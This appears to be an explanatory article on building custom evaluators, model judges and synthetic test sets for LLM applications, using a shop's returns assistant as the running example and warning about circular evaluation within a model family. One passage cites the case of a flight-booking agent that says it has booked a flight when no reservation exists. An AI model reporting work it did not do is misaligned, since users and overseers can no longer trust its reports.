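# Custom evaluators and synthetic test data for LLM applications, and the risk of circular evaluation within a model family

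## The parts of an evaluation and the places where models are reused

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM application is a product built on such a model, such as a customer service chatbot or a tool that summarises contracts. Few developers of these applications train their own model. They pay for access to one from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or download one, and add a prompt (standing instructions) and often retrieval (a search step that fetches relevant documents) and tools (functions that the model can call, such as an order lookup). To find out whether the product works, they give it test questions and grade its answers. Increasingly, they use a language model to write the questions and do the grading, which saves a lot of labour but creates a risk of circular evaluation.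 This happens when the model that writes the test or grades the answers is the same as the one inside the product, or related to it, so that agreement between the two can be mistaken for quality.

Suppose a shop's website has a support assistant that answers questions about returns. The assistant follows a written policy, here a sample from Microsoft's *Generate a synthetic evaluation dataset (preview)*, a documentation page for the company's Foundry platform. Customers get a full refund if they return a product in its original condition within 30 days of purchase. After that, support staff may give store credit at their discretion. Digital goods are not refundable once downloaded. A customer writes that she ordered a coat 33 days ago, that it arrived a week later, that she has never worn it and that she wants her money back. The 30 days run from purchase, so the shop owes her no refund,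 though it may offer credit. An assistant that counts from delivery will wrongly promise her a refund.

The shop cannot learn from a public benchmark how often its assistant makes this mistake. Benchmarks such as MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, compare general models and do not contain the shop's policy or prompt. They can also miss differences that users would notice. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that standard benchmarks could not effectively separate chat models that users strongly preferred from the raw models underneath them. The researchers compared LLaMA-13B, a raw model with competitive benchmark scores, with Vicuna-13B, which they had made by training LLaMA-13B further on good conversations. When asked for three examples of how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life, LLaMA-13B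 gave variations on one phrase about the money supply, while Vicuna-13B explained interest rates, inflation and jobs. Microsoft advises firms to use public benchmarks to narrow the list of candidate models and then to choose among them using private tests.

### How a pass rate comes about

A private test needs a test set, a system under test and an evaluator. The system under test is the whole application, including its model, prompt, retrieval and tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) likewise says that evaluating an agent, which is a model that uses tools over many steps, means evaluating the model and the surrounding software together. It calls a single test with defined inputs and success criteria a task, and each attempt at it a trial. Developers often run several trials of each task because a model's output varies from run to run.

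The evaluator turns an output into a score or a verdict. It can be a person, a few lines of code that look for the words "store credit" in the reply, or a comparison with an answer key (the reference answer for that question). It can also be a model judge, which is a language model prompted to grade outputs, often against a rubric (a list of separate criteria that the judge marks as met or not met). A custom evaluator is one that the developer writes for a particular product. Microsoft (2025) offers code-based and prompt-based custom evaluators in its tools.

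The pass rate is then simple division:

pass rate = trials that the evaluator passes ÷ all trials

If the shop runs 200 questions once each and the evaluator passes 184 replies, the pass rate is 92%. That figure depends on the assistant, on which questions are in the set, and on how the evaluator grades, and some of the evaluator's verdicts can be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may end by saying it has booked the flight when the database holds no reservation. An evaluator that reads only the conversation would pass it.

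### Six jobs for a model

A model can do any of the jobs in such a test, and each of them leaves its mark on the pass rate.

| Role | What the model produces | In the returns example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The output under evaluation | The reply about the coat |
| Writer of inputs | Test questions | A customer's question about a coat bought 33 days ago |
| Writer of answer keys | Reference answers | "No refund is due; store credit is possible" |
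| Writer of criteria | A rubric or grading instructions | "States the deadline correctly" |
| Simulated user | The customer's side of a conversation of several turns | A customer who objects that the parcel came late |
| Judge | A score or verdict | Pass or fail |

A synthetic test set consists of test inputs generated by a model, with or without answer keys. Microsoft recommends synthetic questions before launch, when there are no real conversations to draw on, and for products with little traffic. Synthetic inputs can also help when real conversations exist but are private. *Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) describes an engineer who needs to test a support chatbot but can't use its customer conversations because of data-protection rules. Developers use models for grading mainly to save money and time. Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation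 the gold standard but exceptionally slow and costly.

In 2022 Perez and colleagues examined whether a model could write good evaluation data, with few errors, for a variety of behaviours that no existing test covered. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues took up the idea in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023), using GPT-4 to fill in story templates and produce 5,000 test items about what characters know and believe. Human raters judged these items better than crowd-written ones and as good as expert-written ones. GPT-4 was also one of the six models tested, and it came closest to the human pattern. In the same year Zheng and colleagues gave the model judge its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. By late 2025, 53.3% of organisations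 that ran evaluations used model judges and 59.8% used human review, according to *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by LangChain, which sells tools for building LLM applications. Developers' platforms now supply test sets as well. Databricks' *Streamline AI agent evaluation with new synthetic data capabilities* presents a tool that takes a firm's documents and returns questions, synthetic answers and the source document for each.

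### One family in every role

A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a lineage, such as the versions and sizes of GPT, Claude, Gemini or Qwen. An application developer can fill several of the six roles from one family without deciding to. Microsoft's sample code for Foundry's cloud evaluations asks for "customer service questions about returning defective products" and uses a single variable to set the model that writes the questions, answers them and scores the answers for coherence. Another Foundry sample sets up a retail support agent whose subjects include the return policy, and uses gpt-4.1-mini both as the agent and to write the questions and answer keys.

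Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* suggests using Claude to write additional test cases and brainstorm criteria. According to a comment in one of its code samples, it is generally best practice to evaluate output with a different model from the one that produced it, but the code directly below uses Claude Opus 5 for both. Vendors keep teaching samples short, and changing the judge takes a one-line edit. But a developer who starts from the sample and doesn't make that edit will have the model judging its own output, and she won't be able to tell from the pass rate.

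Suppose one family fills all six roles for the shop, and its models tend to count a return period from delivery, as many real shops do. The input writer produces few questions about returns that are late counted from purchase but on time counted from delivery. When such a question appears, the answer key lists a refund as the correct outcome, and the rubric requires the reply to count the days from delivery. The simulated customer thanks the assistant, and the judge passes the reply because it matches the key. The shop sees a high pass rate even though its assistant grants refunds that its policy doesn't allow.

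Having a person fill only one of these roles may not expose the fault. A person who wrote only the questions might include the coat, but the answer key would still be wrong. If a person wrote the key from the policy instead, the agreement would end immediately, provided that the judge followed the key.

### Three kinds of relatedness

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways in which a model that generates training data can be related to a model that later judges a system trained on that data. The same relations can hold between any two of the six roles.

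- **Same model.** The preferences that shape what the model writes are the ones that shape how it scores.
- **Inheritance.** One model descends from the other, either because a developer fine-tuned it (trained it further) from the other or because a developer trained it on the other's outputs. The judge can be the ancestor or the descendant.
- **Same family.** The models share an architecture and have learned from largely overlapping data, so their preferences and biases tend to go together.

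If the shop's judge were one size larger than the assistant's model, the two would be related by family. If the shop had trained a small open model on GPT's replies and used GPT as the judge, they would be related by inheritance, even though the models come from different vendors. Inheritance is the hardest to detect from outside because, as Li and colleagues point out, most developers do not disclose their training data. A shop can buy its assistant and its judge from two companies and have no way to find out whether one model learned from the other's text.

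### Shared tastes and shared errors

Relatedness can raise a score in two ways. The first is through shared style. A related judge may give higher marks to text that shares its habits of style, format and wording, whatever the content. Suppose two replies both correctly tell the coat customer that no refund is due. One opens with sympathy and lists her options in bullet points, as the judge itself would, and it gets the better score. Researchers call it self-preference when a judge rates its own outputs above equally good ones from unrelated models, and family preference when the favoured outputs come from its relatives. Zheng and colleagues looked for self-preference in 2023 and found that some judges favoured their own answers more than people did, but they had too little data to draw a firm conclusion.

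Shared errors are mistakes that two models make on the same items more often than chance would produce. If the assistant wrongly counts the days from delivery and the judge does the same, the judge will accept the wrong reply as correct, whatever its style.

A judge model can accept a wrong answer to a question it can solve itself. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions, twice per question with the order swapped, and it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 gradings. One of the problems it misjudged was elementary, and GPT-4 solved it correctly when asked separately; the answer it was grading had misled it. Failures fell to 6 of 20 when the prompt had GPT-4 reason step by step, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. The wrong answers came from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, so the experiment does not measure errors that a judge shares with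 the system it grades. It does suggest that there would be little protection against such errors, since a judge with the same misconception as the system has no correct answer of its own to use, and a reference solution helps only if its writer got the question right.

In an invented example, the shop's assistant gives 100 replies, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Two judges pass all 80 right replies. One shares the assistant's misreading and also passes 12 of the wrong replies, for a pass rate of 92%. The other is unrelated to the assistant and passes 4 of the wrong replies, for a pass rate of 84%. A judge's false pass rate is the share of wrong replies it passes, which is 60% for the related judge and 20% for the unrelated one.

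Narrower criteria help against shared tastes. Li and colleagues found the bias strongest on subjective questions and subjective dimensions of judgement, so a criterion such as "helpful" leaves more room for it than "states the deadline correctly". Narrow criteria help much less against shared errors, because a judge that misreads the policy in the same way as the model it grades will mark a wrong deadline as correct. Replacing the judge with code that compares replies with an answer key doesn't help either if a related model wrote the key. The choice of questions can also bias the result. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduces a test of how models handle long texts, warns that items written by a model such as GPT-4o may contain flaws or be inherently easier for a model of the same family.

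### What practitioners say about it

Both the people who build these systems and those who study them worry about circularity. *Judging the Judges* (2025), a paper in information retrieval (the study of search engines), lists circular evaluation among the main dangers of letting a model decide which documents are relevant to a query. At IBM, Santillán Cooper and colleagues interviewed five coworkers in data science, research, engineering and architecture before adding a test data generator to EvalAssist, their tool for writing and refining criteria for model judges. The interviewees raised circularity, which the researchers describe as models being tested against criteria they derived themselves. One worried about models "echoing" their own patterns without adding anything new. Another warned that using model-written material for both training and evaluation could inflate the metrics.

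They also raised the risk of compounded bias, where a bias grows as it passes through several stages of a pipeline. A distinguished engineer called synthetic data a "copy of a copy", in which each round of generation may add inaccuracies, especially in fields with little training data. The shop's pipeline has several such rounds if a model generates questions from the policy, answer keys from the questions, and verdicts from the keys.

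Four of the five people kept synthetic data out of final evaluation or treated it as a last resort. The fifth used it often, for example to expand a client's ten question-and-answer pairs to thirty. We can't tell from five people at one company how common the problem is, and none of them measured it. Santillán Cooper and colleagues call it good practice to generate test data with one model and judge with another, and EvalAssist lets users choose the two separately. A team could technically follow that advice by using two sizes of model from the same family, and both models might still count the 30 days from delivery.

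## Choosing criteria and writing the evaluator

An evaluator finds only the faults it tests for, so a developer needs to know how her application fails before she writes one. The surest way to find out is to read its outputs. The shop can use replies to real customers or, before launch, replies to questions staff typed in during a pilot. Someone who knows the returns policy reads them and writes a short note on each bad reply, such as "counted from delivery" or "dead link". She then groups the notes, counts the notes in each group, and turns every frequent group into a yes-or-no question. Social scientists analyze interview transcripts in a similar way, which they call coding.

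Suppose she reads 60 pilot replies and finds something wrong with 24 of them:

| What went wrong | Replies | Yes-or-no question | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted the 30 days from delivery | 9 | Does the reply reach the right decision on the refund? | Answer key |
| Invented a condition, such as original packaging | 6 | Does the reply state a refund condition that the policy does not contain? | Model judge |
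| Promised store credit that staff may refuse | 5 | Does the reply present store credit as certain? | Model judge |
| Linked to a page that no longer exists | 3 | Does every link in the reply appear on the shop's list? | Code |
| Used the wrong name for the customer | 1 | None yet | None yet |

The delivery mistake comes first because it is the most frequent and costs the shop money. The wrong name came up once and can wait. A general criterion such as "helpful" might have missed most of these faults, since a polite and fluent reply can contain any of them.

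### How criteria change during grading

Developers may want to write criteria without reading outputs first, or to ask a model for them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built EvalGen, a tool that allows both, and observed developers using it. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and proposes criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion. Each check is either a Python function or a prompt for a model judge, and it returns true or false. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches those marks.

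Nine practitioners who had built LLM products each tried it for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The researchers gave them a ready-made application that picked out well-known names from 100 tweets and described each name in a sentence. Seven participants started with criteria and two with grading.

Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, adding new ones when they saw a new kind of bad output and reinterpreting the ones they had. Two began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to pass those with mostly proper nouns. Another noticed that some outputs kept a tweet's hashtag while others turned #Nike into "Nike", and had to decide whether to accept that. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Shankar and colleagues call this pattern criteria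 drift, because people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading.

The study is small, and the participants had little time with a task that wasn't their own, so some of the drift may have come from unfamiliarity. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have ended the drift, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. A shop with written refund rules should see less drift in its criteria for refunds than in its criteria for things such as tone.

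Drift can also lower the standard. Going from "all" to "most" moved it towards what the model already did. If the shop's reader sees fifty replies that promise store credit, she may come to accept the promise, and the pass rate will rise although the assistant is no better. She can guard against this by taking the refund criteria from the policy before she reads, noting the reason for every later change, and regrading the earlier replies after each one. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions for people who use model judges, asks them to record whether they changed their criteria while tuning the judge and what made them stop. The shop also has to read new replies whenever it changes the assistant's model or prompt, since they may fail in new ways.

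### What a model leaves out of the criteria

Models are good at producing a first list of criteria. Eight of the nine EvalGen participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions matched what they wanted, and one said they cured writer's block. But EvalGen drew its suggestions from the prompt, which describes what the developer has already thought of. One of the two people who graded outputs first found rules in them that the prompt didn't contain. A participant who had started from the generated list said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

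Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that generates criteria and checks without a person choosing the criteria. They used two applications, one that wrote product descriptions and one that extracted information from transcripts of medical calls. On the 100 product descriptions, SPADE's nine checks caught 49% of the bad outputs, while EvalGen's four checks, built on criteria that the researchers had chosen, caught 73%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs, which is far too many for most uses. On the 84 medical outputs, having the researchers choose the criteria reduced the number of checks from five to three, but both sets caught only a third of the bad outputs. SPADE's extra checks included one for a neutral tone, which the researchers hadn't thought worth testing.

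If the model that proposes the criteria is related to the system under test, it may omit the criteria that would catch the system's mistakes. In EvalGen's experiments, GPT-4 proposed criteria for outputs that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. The practitioners Santillán Cooper and colleagues studied wanted material grounded in the real world and complained that existing workflows supported edge cases poorly.

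Agreement among judges won't reveal a missing or mistaken criterion. Judges that all follow a checklist with the wrong deadline would agree almost perfectly. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of how agents handle unsolved biomedical questions, had a strong model draft five to eight concrete criteria for each question and then froze the list. The correlation between different model judges was 0.35 when they scored freely on a few abstract dimensions and 0.82 when they used the frozen criteria. *OpenBioRQ* left the comparison with human experts for later.

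Having a person correct the model's list is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people who only correct evaluation material end up rubber-stamping it. The shop does better to write its own notes first and then ask a model what they leave out. Two questions from Chehbouni and colleagues are worth asking about any list, whoever wrote it: what do the criteria miss, and whose values do they embed?

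### Code checks

Once the questions are settled, the shop should pick the simplest evaluator that works for each one. It should try code first, then an answer key, and use a model judge only for the questions that remain.

Code can check any criterion that can be stated exactly, such as whether a reply stays under 150 words, whether its links are on a list, or whether the order database shows a refund after the conversation. It costs almost nothing to run, gives the same result every time, and doesn't favor any model's style. Developers can also read it. Several EvalGen participants wanted to inspect the candidate functions and choose among them, though one said that for functions longer than about ten lines, looking at the results would be easier.

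Code evaluators can fail because they match text literally. To keep bad reviews out of the product descriptions, SPADE produced a function that searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", but a negative description can easily avoid those phrases. In the shop's case, a search for "store credit" would pass a reply that says "we never give store credit". When a model writes the code, the code can also test for something other than what the user meant. Two EvalGen participants asked for outputs without hashtags and received the same function, which looked for the # character. One was happy to see "Nike" listed without the symbol, but the other wanted names from hashtags left out altogether.

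An entailment model is a small language model trained only to decide whether one statement follows from another, and it offers a middle option between code and a model judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) used one to compare each claim in an answer with the source documents. It found 92.7% of the errors that human annotators had marked, against 91.5% for a Gemini judge with the same documents, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On news summaries, which reword their source heavily, it did little better than chance. Such a model might therefore suit a shop's AI assistant that quotes its policy closely, but would not suit one that paraphrases freely.

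### Answer keys

An answer key works where a question has one right outcome, as the question about the coat does. If the shop's assistant records a decision with each reply, such as "refund", "possible credit" or "neither", code can compare that decision with the key. Comparing free text with the key usually requires a model, but this is easier than judging the reply from scratch. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, the judge, Qwen3-32B, received the reference answer and gave a yes-or-no verdict. The paper reports that these verdicts matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers from GPT-5.2, a model from a different vendor.

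One of the two main ways a key can fail is by being too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests question answering about statutes, compared a model judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with those of human raters. They agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge failed 10.8% that the raters accepted, for example because an answer was correct but left out detail, and passed only 0.9% that they rejected. The judge's pass rate would therefore be 62.1%, compared with 72% from the human raters. If the shop's key mentions store credit, the judge might fail a reply that correctly refuses the refund but leaves out the credit. The shop decides whether that reply should fail and writes its decision into the key.

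The answer key can also be wrong. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the maths and reasoning questions in Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench, and found that 15 were incorrect or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. Good keys take a long time to produce. For the researchers' own test, finance professionals needed about an hour to write and verify each question and answer.

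### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues then measured how much a key helps a judge. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions, 160 on business and finance and 40 from MT-Bench, and had three people grade each answer as correct or incorrect. They dropped the 14% of answers that received no clear verdict. Five of the models then graded the remaining answers with no key, with a key the judge had written itself, and with a human-written key.

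The researchers measured agreement with the human graders by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. They also split the questions by whether the judge had answered them correctly when it took the test itself. The table gives the judges' agreement with people on the questions they had got wrong, when they graded one answer at a time:

| Judge | No key | Its own key | Human-written key |
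|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a human key, the judges did little better than chance on these questions. On the questions they could answer, agreement without a key ranged from 0.23 to 0.61, and a human key raised it to between 0.43 and 0.73. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from two options for a question it had got wrong, agreement was 0.30 without a key, 0.16 with its own key, and 0.83 with a human key.

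A key helps because it is correct, and a person doesn't have to write every word of it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together reached 0.69 with human-written keys and 0.61 with GPT-4o's human-verified answers. They reached 0.46 with no key and 0.21 with deliberately wrong keys. The shop could therefore let a model draft its keys, as long as someone who knows the policy checks each one.

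These judges are old by now. Current models would answer more of the finance questions correctly, so they would be unreliable judges on fewer questions. But some facts aren't available to any general model. Even a very capable judge can't determine whether this shop counts from purchase or from delivery unless someone gives it the policy or a correct key.

### Scores, pairs and rubrics

A model judge is for questions that neither code nor an answer key can settle, such as whether a reply presents store credit as certain. It can handle any wording, but each verdict requires a model call, and people have to label a sample of outputs to establish how far to trust it. Its failures are also harder to notice than a bug in ten lines of code. The judge can score each output, choose the better of two, or work through a rubric.

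Single scores are often less precise than they look. In ELITR-Bench, Thonet and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers from 1 to 10, but according to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), the scores separated only three levels of quality, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several numeric scales and found that people and models agreed best on 0–5 in most cases, so a developer who must use a number should keep the scale short.

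A subtler problem is that more questions can't remove one judge's leanings. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgements and split the variation in scores into parts. One part, σ²ₛ, comes from real differences between the systems under test. Another, σ²ₛⱼ, comes from particular judges rating particular systems higher or lower than other judges do. As the number of questions grows, the reliability of a single judge approaches

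σ²ₛ ÷ (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ)

and stays there. A judge's taste for its own family would be part of σ²ₛⱼ, so a shop that doubles its test set would get a steadier score with the same tilt in it. For scores from 0 to 5 on MT-Bench questions, Anand put this ceiling at 0.798 with six current judges and at 0.600 when the panel also included three others, one of them deliberately weak. When the judges chose between two answers instead, the ceiling rose to 0.986, though that figure rests on only 11 systems. A high ceiling means that the judges rank systems alike. They could still all be wrong together.

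*JudgmentBench* (2026) compared scoring against a rubric with choosing between pairs on 30 legal tasks, using documents that models wrote to three different levels of quality. Practising lawyers recovered the intended order substantially better when they chose between pairs, and *JudgmentBench* reports the same pattern for model graders.

Pairwise choice has its own weaknesses. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features that judges like but that don't improve an answer, which reversed about 35% of pairwise choices and only 9% of absolute scores. A related judge's stylistic preferences could have the same effect. Pairwise choice also can't produce a pass rate, because one version of the assistant wins even if both promise the coat customer a refund. The shop can use it to choose between two prompts, but it is much less suited to deciding whether either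 is fit to launch.

The order of the two answers also affects the judge's choice. Anand found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first rather than second. If two versions were equally good and there were no ties, the one shown first would win about 54.3% of the time, and a developer who always put her new version first could mistake that for progress. The standard remedy is order swapping, which doubles the number of calls because the judge compares A with B, then B with A. If its choice changes with the order, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises calling a tie or sending the case to a person.

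Rubrics can grow very large. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, uses 48,562 yes-or-no criteria that physicians wrote, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics. The survey also describes SedarEval, which lists points to award and points to deduct separately so that a grader can distinguish a correct answer with a serious flaw from a wrong answer with some merit. When a rubric offers several score options, scoring resembles a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges are biased toward options at certain positions in the list, and that a few random reorderings are enough to reduce the error for most models.

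### Yes, no or can't tell

A yes-or-no verdict works best for most of the shop's criteria. The shop can count the verdicts to get a pass rate, and a person can check each one without having to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. When the judge is wrong, the shop can see which criterion it got wrong.

There is some evidence against limiting judges to binary verdicts. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of how well judges grade agents' tool calls, let judges answer 0, 0.5 or 1. When the researchers converted the middle verdicts to make the scale binary, the new ranking of judges bore almost no relation to the old one, and the paper recommends keeping the three levels. However, the conversion counted every middle verdict as correct, which rewarded judges for hedging. The result is therefore stronger evidence against converting a scale to binary afterwards than against asking judges a yes-or-no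 question from the start.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that some items are ambiguous enough for careful people to defend either answer. A forced choice hides this ambiguity, and different raters resolve it in different ways. In an experiment on rating toxic comments, the usual way of validating judges selected one that performed 34% worse than the one selected by the researchers' method, which accounts for the ambiguity. They suggest adding a "maybe" option. If the assistant writes "you might be able to get something back for the coat", it's unclear whether that offers a refund, so the judge should be able to answer "maybe". The shop can send such replies to a person for review. If one criterion produces many of them, its question probably needs rewording.

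### What the judge should receive

Kumar and colleagues gave judges the same outputs with and without the material that the outputs were meant to follow. One question was about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give enough information. The judge found no fault with this reply in any of three runs without the passages, but when it was given them, it identified one that contained a price range per square foot.

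The researchers measured judges' balanced accuracy on 1,100 claims with human labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad items a judge flags and the share of good items it doesn't flag, so chance is 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest and didn't close the gap. Only 32 of the 81 predictions the researchers tested met the numerical threshold they had set in advance, so some of the smaller effects need repeating, but the gain from the source appeared in all eleven datasets behind these claims.

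Extra material can make the judge less accurate. The judge raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer with no document, 7.5 with the right document, and 20.9 with a document belonging to another item. For news summaries, adding a correct human-written summary to the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, because the judge treated true sentences as errors when the reference summary omitted them. On questions with a single right answer, though, adding the reference to the source raised balanced accuracy by 0.051. So the shop should give the judge an answer key when the question is whether a refund is due, and leave out model replies when the question is whether the wording is clear.

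The judge should receive the whole returns policy, even if the assistant worked from an extract. If a search step returns the wrong paragraph, a reply can follow it faithfully and still mislead the customer, and a judge that has only that paragraph can't detect the error. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) reports on an assistant that answers students' policy questions. GPT-5.4 judged the replies, with the text the assistant had retrieved as context. On a scale from 0 to 2, the judge's average score for following that text was close to the human average (1.667 against 1.632), but its average for correctness was further above the human one (1.442 against 1.240).

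When a policy is too long to include in full, the judge can be given only the three source sentences nearest each claim. Kumar and colleagues found that this preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors but produced somewhat more false alarms. Numbering the sentences and making the judge cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, with almost no drop in errors found.

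### How tools define a custom evaluator

Evaluation tools generally treat a custom evaluator as a function that takes an output, often with the input and other material, and returns a score or a true-or-false verdict. In promptfoo, a public tool described by Shankar and colleagues, developers write a criterion such as "The response is not apologetic" in a configuration file, and a model applies it using either a ready-made grading prompt or one the developers supply. Microsoft similarly divides evaluators into code-based and prompt-based ones.

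Ready-made evaluators also contain choices that the developer should know about. RAGAS, a library for testing applications with retrieval, has an evaluator called Answer Accuracy, which *Judge's Verdict* (2025) sets out. Two judge prompts compare the reply with the reference answer, each presenting the two texts in a different order. Each returns 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for an exact one, and the final score is

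½ × (first score ÷ 4 + second score ÷ 4)

If the assistant refuses the coat refund without mentioning store credit, one prompt might return 4 and the other 2, for a score of 0.75. The shop can't tell from that score what is missing. Kumar and colleagues point out that standard judge templates also have no field for the policy or system prompt that the application was supposed to follow. The shop has to add one for its policy.

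### A judge prompt for the returns assistant

Chehbouni and colleagues list the parts of a judge prompt as a role, instructions, criteria with definitions, references, the input and the form of the output. A short prompt for the second row of the shop's table could read:

> You check a support assistant's replies against the shop's returns policy.
>
> **Policy:** (1) Customers get a full refund if they return a product in its original condition within 30 days of purchase. (2) After that, staff may give store credit at their discretion. (3) Digital goods are not refundable once downloaded.
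>
> **Customer's message:** [message]
>
> **Assistant's reply:** [reply]
>
> **Question:** Does the reply state a refund condition that the policy does not contain? A refund condition is any rule about who can get money back, for which goods, or by when. Rewording a rule is fine. Changing a deadline, or the date it runs from, adds a new condition.
>
> Quote each refund condition in the reply and give the number of the policy sentence that supports it, or write "none". Then answer YES, NO or CANNOT TELL. Ignore tone and length.

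A YES verdict here means the reply fails. Suppose the assistant tells the coat customer, "Our 30-day refund period runs from the date of purchase, and you bought the coat 33 days ago, so we can't refund it. I can ask a colleague about store credit." The judge should quote the 30-day period, cite sentence 1 and answer NO, so the reply passes.

A bad reply might be: "Your coat arrived 26 days ago, so you're still within 30 days of delivery. Send it back unworn for a full refund." The judge should quote "within 30 days of delivery", find no sentence that supports it and answer YES. The prompt mentions the date from which a deadline runs because the shop's reader had seen this mistake in the pilot. That line gives even a judge that tends to count from delivery something explicit to check against, but it can't protect against shared mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

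The prompt would pass a third reply: "Of course! Send the coat back and we'll refund you in full." That reply contains no false condition because it contains no conditions, but it promises money the shop doesn't owe. To catch it, the shop needs the answer key from the first row of its table.

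## Generating test inputs with a model

The shop has written its evaluators and now needs questions to run them on. The 60 pilot replies showed which faults to look for, but probably few pilot customers wrote in just after the deadline, and perhaps none asked about a downloaded game. A language model can write the missing questions in minutes.

Synthetic inputs can fill in before launch or replace private messages, and Husain and Shankar (2025), in *What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?*, also recommend them for testing a known failure that seldom comes up. The shop might wait months for ten customers whose parcels arrived late and who then missed the deadline. Synthetic inputs also help with languages that have few examples. The usual workaround is to translate English questions, which can leave unnatural wording and cultural references that make no sense to the new audience.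 Sordo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR-E*, describe a generator built at Deutsche Bank that writes questions directly in the language to be tested.

The shop can't use synthetic questions to measure how common a failure is, because it decides how many questions of each kind to generate. It should also fix obvious problems before generating questions to test for them. For example, if the assistant's prompt never mentions digital goods, the shop should first add the rule for them.

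### A grid of dimensions

If the shop asks a model for test questions about returns, it will get many versions of "How do I send something back?" Husain and Shankar suggest first choosing a few dimensions along which customers' messages differ, starting from the failures the developer expects. The developer writes roughly 20 combinations by hand to get to know the problem, then produces more with a model or a program. A model turns each combination into a message in a separate prompt, because separating the two steps makes the phrasing less repetitive.

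The shop's grid could look like this:

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Topic | Counting the 30 days; original condition; store credit; digital goods; faulty goods; return postage |
| Customer | First-time buyer; regular who writes tersely; annoyed customer; someone writing in a second language |
| Condition | Gives all the facts; leaves out a fact that matters; believes a rule that is wrong |

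Six topics, four customers and three conditions make 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 cells. Three drafts per cell make 216 questions.

A developer can also have a model propose the combinations. Husain and Shankar find that this gives more realistic combinations but misses rare ones. They prefer it when most of the full grid would make no sense. Here nearly all 72 combinations make sense, so a short program can list them.

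The program should also supply the facts. For the cell with an annoyed customer who is wrong about how to count the 30 days, it could supply three pairs of dates: bought 33 days ago and delivered 26 days ago, bought 31 and delivered 29, and bought 58 and delivered 28. The model then writes a message using each pair, such as "Coat came 26 days ago, you say 30 days, so where's my refund? Ordered it 33 days ago if that helps." Without the dates, a model may well write "a few weeks ago", which is too vague to test the deadline.

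### Discarding drafts

Some of the 216 drafts will be useless. In an invented but plausible run, the shop's filters give these results:

| Filter | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 216 |
| Duplicates | 38 | 178 |
| Implausible messages | 21 | 157 |
| Questions that the policy can't answer | 34 of 49 | 123 |

Software usually finds duplicates with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program compares the lists and removes any draft that is too close to an earlier one. However, an embedding model gives "I bought it 29 days ago" and "I bought it 31 days ago" almost identical lists, even though the shop would refund only the first customer. The program should therefore remove a draft only if its facts also match the earlier draft's.

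An implausible message is one that no customer would send, such as one in which a first-time buyer cites the second sentence of the returns policy. A person is the best judge of whether a message is plausible, and can read 216 short messages in an afternoon.

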